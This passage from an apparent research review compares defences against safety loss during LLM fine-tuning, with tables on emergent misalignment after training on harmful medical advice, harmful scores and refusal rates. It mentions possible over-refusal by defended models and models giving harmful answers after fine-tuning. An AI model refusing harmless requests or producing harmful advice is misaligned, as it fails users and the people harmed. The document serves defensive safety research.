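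The KL penalty isn't always the best method either. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested it and several other methods on Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, the first two columns come from models trained on harmful medical advice. The last column gives accuracy on algebra problems in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings, so the model has to depart from its usual answers.

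| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful medical advice | Algebra accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| 5% random harmless data | 4.4% | 52.0% | 38.2% |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.5% | 52.4% | 38.5% |

Misaligned models predicted the selected examples much less well than an aligned model did. These examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment without slowing learning, though each result comes from a single run.

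These results differ from those of Azarbal and colleagues partly because the methods differ. Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the task data, so it directly penalized any new answers the task required. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate safety data. The harmless data that worked when mixed in were also much more varied than the 300 examples that failed. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test a weight projector, but one designed to prevent emergent misalignment would have to outperform a method as simple as adding 5% of well-chosen data.

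### Safety measured together with capability

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested Safe LoRA on models that had learned their tasks as well as possible. They argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that many earlier comparisons used arbitrary training settings. They trained four models on four tasks with checkable answers, tried four LoRA configurations for up to five passes through the training data, and picked the most accurate version for each method. They then used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the models' answers to 1,840 harmful prompts.

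Safe LoRA had a lower harmful score than ordinary LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and a higher one in the other five. It also had lower accuracy in 11 of the 16. Some of the results, with accuracy first and harmful score second, were:

| Model and task | Original model | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science reasoning | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
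| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science reasoning | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% / 27.0% | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% |

In the first row, Safe LoRA halved the harmful score and lost less than one point of accuracy. But on science reasoning, it made both 8B models less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA did. Because the results are mixed, a developer would have to test Safe LoRA on their own model and task.

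Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered Qwen3-4B's harmful score from 27.0% to 8.5%. A projector that kept the original model's answers to harmful prompts would have prevented most of that improvement.

Safe LoRA's largest apparent improvement, in the last row, may mostly reflect a fault in the measurement. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Safe LoRA reduced the incoherence, so the harmful score could fall sharply even if the method prevented little real harm. The same fault could affect the scores for GuardSpace and CWAC on sentiment and news topics, where the training answers are also short labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the answers are before interpreting a harmful score.

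The results also depended on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Most models became less safe during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, so studies that stop after one pass may exaggerate the drift.

### Many defences in one library

SafeTune, the library that Seth and colleagues released in September 2026, lets researchers run many published defences with the same models, data and tests. The SafeTune paper compares defences including SafeGrad, AsFT and Safe LoRA. It discusses GuardSpace and CWAC but doesn't run them, so its results can't show how well null-space projectors do against the alternatives.

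After training on legal data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 51.9% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and 93.6% with SafeGrad, averaged over seven benchmarks. After training on code, Llama-3.2-3B refused 13.6% with ordinary LoRA and 89.0% with SafeGrad. SafeGrad also raised the larger model's accuracy by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 10.1 points on legal questions, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The text labels these results "SafeGrad/Vaccine", although Vaccine is a different defence, so it is unclear which method produced them.

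Both refusal rates are higher than the original models' 80.3% and 78.1%. The defended models may have become safer, or they may refuse too much. SafeTune can measure refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, but the comparison doesn't include these measurements.

AsFT and six other training-time defences barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't transfer to other model families, where refusal rates were at most 22%. Safe LoRA matched SafeGrad's gain in maths accuracy. All these results come from single runs with one pass through the data, and Seth and colleagues warn against ranking methods by small differences.

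### Models, tasks and judges

The experiments on GuardSpace, CWAC, Safe LoRA and SafeAnchor used models with at most 9 billion weights, and those on WSR-Tune used models with up to 13 billion. Kaczér and colleagues tested a 32-billion-weight model, but without a projector. Even GPT-3 was far larger than any of these, so nobody knows whether these defences work at the size of the most capable models.

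The tasks are also small. GuardSpace's main tests use 1,000 training examples and CWAC's use 5,000. Sentiment labelling, news topic classification and GSM8K appear often, and they require far less new behaviour than working as a programmer or a medical adviser. The safety tests are mostly single, explicit requests. Seth and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several turns or instructions hidden in documents, and the CWAC researchers list advanced jailbreaks and subtler harms as open problems.

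The papers' judges differ too much for their scores to be comparable. GuardSpace and CWAC use a classifier from the BeaverTails project, Safe LoRA uses GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5, and WSR-Tune counts answers that don't begin with a standard refusal. Even for a single model, the choice of benchmark and judge can reverse the conclusion. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of harmful requests on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench.

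Agreeing on a classifier wouldn't be enough to make scores comparable across papers either. The GuardSpace and CWAC papers both used AsFT as a baseline when training Llama-2-7B on harmless GSM8K data, but AsFT's harmful score was 2.4% in the GuardSpace paper and 20.3% in the CWAC paper.
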